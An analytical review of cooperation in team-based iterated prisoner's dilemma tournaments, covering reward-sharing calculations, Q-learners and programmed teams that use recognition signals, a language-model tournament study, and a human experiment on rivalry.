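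The earlier calculations predict that new learners in ordinary self-play would learn to always defect with individual payoffs and always cooperate with summed payoffs, whether trained with PPO or MA-POCA. Tit-for-tat would be more likely if a learner with individual payoffs faced a mix of strong reciprocators and defectors. PPO should then be able to find it too, so the experimenter would need to run both algorithms against the same mix before crediting MA-POCA.

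## Tournaments between teams

In a tournament between teams, sharing reward with teammates increases an agent's incentive to cooperate with them, and subtracting a rival's score reduces its incentive to cooperate with that rival. If agents can see who is on which team, they should learn to always cooperate with teammates and always defect against everyone else. Conditional play becomes useful mainly when agents have to work out from another player's moves whether it is a teammate.

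### What cooperation is worth to a team

Suppose two teams enter a tournament in which every player meets every other player, including its teammates. Each player's reward is its own team's total payoff minus the rival team's. A match between teammates works as it does with shared reward alone. Each act of cooperation adds b − c to the reward, or 1 in the running example, before counting anything the teammate does in return.

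A match between rivals adds the difference between their payoffs. If x₁ and x₂ are their rates of cooperation over a long match, this difference is

(bx₂ − cx₁) − (bx₁ − cx₂) = (b + c)(x₂ − x₁).

A reactive opponent returns a fraction r of the learner's extra cooperation, so each act of cooperation changes the learner's reward by

(b + c)(r − 1).

Since r is never greater than 1, cooperating never increases the reward. With b = 2 and c = 1, it lowers the reward by 3 against a rival that ignores the learner's moves and by 0.6 against one that plays (0.9, 0.1). Against tit-for-tat it doesn't change the reward, so even then a member of the other team has no reason to cooperate.

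A gradient learner that sees team labels can keep separate cooperation probabilities, p and q, for teammates and rivals. It raises both with teammates until it always cooperates, and lowers both with rivals until it always defects. Radke and colleagues' agents learned the same division at b = 2 from team reward alone, without any penalty for the other teams' success.

With more than two teams, there is less to gain from hurting any one of them. If a team's reward is its total minus the average total of its rivals, the reciprocity threshold for cooperating with an outsider is the same as in a tournament between individuals, with the number of teams in place of the number of players. Six players could be arranged in three ways:

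| Arrangement | Matches between teammates | Threshold against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams of three | 6 of 15 | 1 |
| Three teams of two | 3 of 15 | 0.8 |
| Six individuals | none | 0.64 |

With three teams, cooperating once with an outsider that plays tit-for-tat adds 0.5 to the reward instead of 0. Cooperating with a teammate is still worth at least b − c, unless the teammate responds by cooperating less.

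### When players can't see who is on their team

Without team labels, a player has to use one strategy for everyone, at least at the start of a match. Let m be the chance that its opponent is a teammate. If opponents don't respond to its moves, each act of cooperation is worth

m(b − c) − (1 − m)(b + c),

which is positive only if m is above (b + c)/(2b), or 3/4 in the running example. In a tournament between two equal teams, fewer than half of a player's opponents are teammates. With two teams of three, m is 0.4 and each act of cooperation is worth −1.4. New learners that respond very little to each other would therefore learn to defect even against their own teammates.

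A team that already played tit-for-tat would do much better. Suppose three tit-for-tat players face a team of three constant defectors, and every match lasts ten rounds. The tit-for-tat players earn 60 points from their three matches with each other and lose 9 in their nine matches against the defectors. The defectors earn nothing from each other and 18 from the tit-for-tat players. The tit-for-tat team therefore wins the tournament by 51 to 18, even though its players lose every match against the defectors.

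A secret signal could work even better. If team members could recognise each other instantly and without losing points, they could cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. They would beat the tit-for-tat team 78 to 51. A real signal takes some rounds to send and might lose the team points, but the team would stay ahead as long as it lost fewer than 27.

### Q-learners that developed a signal

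In *Learning multiagent coordination in the absence of communication channels*, Goodman (2018) trained Q-learners in a tournament where such a signal was useful. The payoffs were Axelrod's 5, 3, 1 and 0. Five fixed strategies took part: tit-for-tat, tit-for-two-tats (which defects only after two defections in a row), grim trigger, always-defect and always-cooperate. Each player met every other player once and could not see its opponent's identity or any other match.

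The player with the highest score received the sum of everyone's points, and the others received nothing. Goodman trained either a single learner or a pair that split any prize equally. The learners could discover how long a match lasted and win by defecting in the last round, so Goodman subtracted 3 points per opponent from each learner's score.

The Q-tables had a separate entry for every possible match history. A six-round match has 1,365 histories after which a player must choose a move, which a table can cover. When training a pair, Goodman updated one learner for 300 tournaments and kept the other's table fixed, then switched. This gave each learner a partner that changed only occasionally, though both still made some random moves.

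The single learner found a winning strategy for six-round matches within 500 training tournaments. At first it played aggressively, cooperating with tit-for-tat just enough to finish ahead. Without the learner, tit-for-tat would have won. Over 20,000 tournaments the learner became more cooperative, sometimes even giving in to the constant defector, because the prize includes the losers' points. Once it was winning, it could increase its reward by letting the others score more, as long as none overtook it. But the best strategy left it only narrowly ahead, so small changes in its play could turn a win into a loss.

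The pairs learned to win tournaments with matches longer than five rounds, and their performance fell only slightly as matches got longer. One agent became a leader that tried to finish first, and the other became its helper. All the winning pairs used the first two rounds to identify each other:

1. The leader defects and the helper cooperates.
2. The leader cooperates. In the example Goodman analyses in detail, so does the helper.
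3. From then on, the leader defects and the helper cooperates.

The helper can recognise the leader because the leader opens with a defection and then cooperates, which none of the five fixed strategies does. The leader learns less about the helper, whose first two moves could also come from tit-for-two-tats or always-cooperate. The leader doesn't need to tell these three players apart, because it can exploit them all. Goodman notes that the leader played the same way against the helper as against tit-for-two-tats. Against the other players, the helper defected often enough to stop them from winning.

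Only one of the pair had to come first, so they didn't cooperate with each other. In a six-round match with the moves listed above, the leader scores 28 and the helper 3. If both always cooperated, they would score 18 each, which is five more points in total but ten fewer for the leader. When a team's reward depends on its highest score rather than its total, one member can therefore help the team most by letting the other exploit it.

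The helper's strategy is conditional but not reciprocal. It cooperates with a player that sends the opening signal, and keeps cooperating even when that player defects. A test against a constant cooperator and a constant defector could miss this behaviour, because neither opponent sends the signal.

Goodman also combined leaders and helpers from 20 separate training runs. In 85 per cent of cases, at least one combination could win the tournament, and in 58 per cent of those, either run could supply the leader and the other the helper. The paper doesn't make clear whether these percentages count individual runs or pairs of runs. In two cases, three combinations worked, which suggests that at least one agent could play either role.

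Agents that had never met could coordinate because the signal also suited their roles. Opening with defection suits an agent that later exploits others, and Goodman points out that either agent would do worse against the fixed strategies if it used the wrong opening. But all 20 runs used the same five opponents, and the signal might not work with others. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat opens with defection and then copies the other player's last move. Against a player that opened with cooperation, it would also defect and then cooperate, so a helper could mistake it for the leader.

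### Signals written by people

Human programmers had designed similar teams years earlier. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) describes the Southampton team that won the 2004 competition. Glynatsi and Knight count 60 Southampton programs, but Rogers and colleagues say they entered four teams of 28, or 112 programs in a field of 223. The University of Southampton (2004) stressed that the programs could still work when moves were sometimes misinterpreted.

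Each program opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a code. Helpers cooperated with each other, let the leader exploit them and defected against everyone else. The leader played tit-for-tat against outsiders. If a helper classified its opponent as another helper but the opponent then kept defecting, the helper started defecting too.

A longer code is harder for an outsider to match by accident, but it leaves fewer moves for cooperation. In Rogers and colleagues' experiments without errors, the best length was about seven moves. Errors make longer codes less reliable, because both players must make every move of their codes correctly. If each move has a 10 per cent chance of error, both players complete a code of L moves with probability 0.9²ᴸ, which is 53 per cent for three moves and 23 per cent for seven.

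Rogers and colleagues solved this problem with error-correcting codes, which add moves to a signal so that a program can still recognise it when some moves are wrong. A 15-move code that could correct three errors let teammates recognise each other 89 per cent of the time. In tests against 18 other strategies, a leader with four helpers averaged 2.57 points per round, compared with 2.22 for the best outsider and 2.10 for ordinary tit-for-tat. The leader used tit-for-tat against players it didn't recognise, so its advantage came from its helpers.

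The helpers also finished ahead of every outsider, averaging about 2.29. Errors disrupt cooperation between players that retaliate, but teammates that have recognised each other can ignore an occasional defection. In this setting, recognising teammates worked better than reciprocity. In tournaments without errors, where reciprocal players can cooperate steadily, helpers that sacrifice points for a leader usually do poorly.

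In *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Slany and Kienreich describe a rival team with the same division of roles: a leader, the "Godfather", supported by helpers called "Hitmen". In a 200-round match, each extra helper gives its leader up to 1,000 points, but gives an outsider that also defects only 200. They estimate that 100 more helpers would have raised their leader's 2004 score from 96,291 to 196,291, enough to win comfortably. The following year, their Godfather won the standard tournament with 20 Hitmen.

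Winning such a tournament is therefore weak evidence that a leader's own strategy is good. Organisers also can't easily exclude teams. In a 2005 event that allowed only one entry per team, Slany and Kienreich noticed two low-scoring programs that kept cooperating while the winner defected against them. They first suspected collusion, but the two programs also gave points to Slany and Kienreich's own unrelated entry. They concluded that the winner had most likely triggered this behaviour by accident.

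Knight and colleagues trained three strategies without a reward-sharing rule. Half of each starting population played the strategy being trained, and the other half played a single rival strategy. This resembles a tournament between two teams, because the trained strategy succeeds when its copies outscore the rival. Two of the three strategies developed a handshake. One of them opened with two cooperations and a defection, and cooperated with opponents that did the same. It also retaliated against later defections.

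Knight and colleagues trained the third strategy with a 1 per cent chance of error. It had no opening code, cooperated with anyone that cooperated and tolerated only a few defections before defecting for good. Errors may have made a code less useful, but the population was also smaller and the strategy simpler, so one example isn't enough to tell which difference mattered.

### Language models given team goals

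Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, tested whether competition between teams makes language models more cooperative. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3 14b, Phi4 reasoning and Cogito 14b. Each tournament had six players, all running the same model. Tonini and Galke compared three conditions, with five tournaments per model in each:

- **Individual:** Every player met all the others. Its goal was to have the highest personal score.
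- **Rivals only:** The players formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. The goal was the highest team score.
- **Combined:** The players formed the same teams but played everyone, including teammates. The goal was the highest team and personal score.

The researchers gave the models these goals in a prompt and did not train them. After every five rounds, the model wrote a plan, criticised it and revised it. The prompt called the moves "action_a" and "action_b", and players could leave a match early. The paper's payoff table gives −1 to a lone cooperator and 0 to each player for mutual defection, while the prompt gives 0 to a lone cooperator and 1 to each player for mutual defection. The models acted on the prompt's payoffs, which match Axelrod's.

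| Model | Individual | Rivals only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke predicted that cooperation would be highest in the combined condition. This was true of Qwen3 and Phi4 but not of Cogito. All three models cooperated more with teammates than with rivals in that condition, and the difference was largest for Phi4 and smallest for Cogito.

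These results partly fit the team calculation. If players always cooperated with teammates and never with rivals, and all matches were equally long, they would cooperate 40 per cent of the time in the combined condition and never in the rivals-only condition. Phi4 came closest to this pattern. Cogito cooperated in more than half of its moves even in the rivals-only condition. Tonini and Galke suggest that Cogito understood the game less well, because it did worse on questions about the rules, the score and its opponents' behaviour.

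The experiment doesn't show that rivalry made teammates cooperate more. The rivals-only condition had no matches between teammates, so adding those matches could raise the average by itself. If Phi4 still cooperated with rivals 13 per cent of the time in the combined condition, and all matches were equally long, it would need to cooperate with teammates about 88 per cent of the time to reach the overall rate of 43 per cent. A shared goal alone could produce that much cooperation between teammates. Isolating the effect of rivalry would require another condition, in which players had a team and a shared goal but no opposing team.

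Cooperation in the first round of a match is harder to explain. The prompt did not include the opponent's identity or team in that round, but Qwen3 cooperated 39 per cent of the time in the combined condition, compared with 27 per cent in the individual condition. For Phi4 the rates were 43 and 29 per cent. With the prompt's payoffs, cooperating instead of defecting adds 1 or 3 points to the team's total against a teammate, but reduces the team's lead by 5 points against a rival. Since only two of a player's five possible opponents are teammates, first-round cooperation lowers the team's lead on average unless it leads to enough cooperation later. The models may have cooperated to get a good start with a possible teammate, or may simply have responded to the mention of teams.

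The differences in first-round cooperation are also uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the individual and combined conditions overlap for both models. Players in the same tournament react to each other, so five tournaments also provide less evidence than the number of moves suggests. Tonini and Galke don't report how often the models cooperated after each of an opponent's moves, so their results don't show whether the models reciprocated. Because the models were responding to stated goals, the results also don't show what agents would learn from a team reward.

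### Rivalry without a prize

*Unity Through Rivalry*, by Stringhi, Albertazzi and Gil-Gallen, reports an experiment with people that separated competition from payment. The 94 participants played the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs and got a new partner after each match. Each player earned 32 points for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. These payoffs came from the game least favourable to cooperation in Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learning experiments. After every round, the match continued with probability 0.75.

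In the tournament condition, each pair competed with another pair for the higher combined score, but the two pairs never played each other. After each match, players learned only whether their pair had won, lost or tied. Winning earned no money; the researchers paid everyone for their own points, as in the control condition.

Players who wanted to win therefore had an extra reason to cooperate with their partner, and they had no way to hurt their rivals. Cooperating instead of defecting raised the pair's total by 12 points if the partner defected and by 2 if the partner cooperated. But defecting still earned the player more money in any single round.

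People in the tournament condition cooperated in 54.9 per cent of first rounds, compared with 38.7 per cent in the control condition. The difference grew with experience, reaching almost 22 percentage points in the last quarter of decisions. Over all rounds, the rates were 36.2 and 31.4 per cent. That difference was not statistically significant overall, but it was in the last quarter.

Stringhi and colleagues also estimated which strategies people used in the later matches:

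| Strategy | Control | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 38% | 23% |
| Suspicious tit-for-tat | 34% | 20% |
| Tit-for-tat | 16% | 20% |
| Grim trigger | 6% | 19% |
| More lenient versions of grim trigger | 3% | 14% |
| Cooperate for two or three rounds, then defect | 3% | 4% |

The share of conditional strategies that open with cooperation rose from about 25 to 53 per cent. Most of the increase came from grim trigger and its lenient versions, while the share playing tit-for-tat changed little. The standard errors for the four most common strategies were mostly between 6 and 8 percentage points, so the overall shift is more convincing than the change in any one strategy.

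Rivalry may therefore have done more to make people cooperate first than to make them reciprocate. Without it, many already used conditional strategies such as suspicious tit-for-tat, which reciprocates but cooperates only after the other player does. The experiment also can't separate the wish to win from the other effects of being on a team and hearing each match's result.

Stringhi and colleagues explain the shift with a model in which players value winning for its own sake. That preference makes grim trigger worthwhile even for players who give the future slightly less weight. A reinforcement-learning agent has no such preference unless its reward includes one, so announcing a winner without changing the reward would not affect what it learned.

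An experimenter could reproduce part of this incentive by adding a bonus for the pair's combined score, which amounts to partial reward sharing. In the running example, a bonus of a quarter of the pair's total lowers the reciprocity threshold from 1/2 to 1/3. That could be enough for players that already reciprocate somewhat, as many of the people in this experiment did, but not for new learners that hardly respond to each other.
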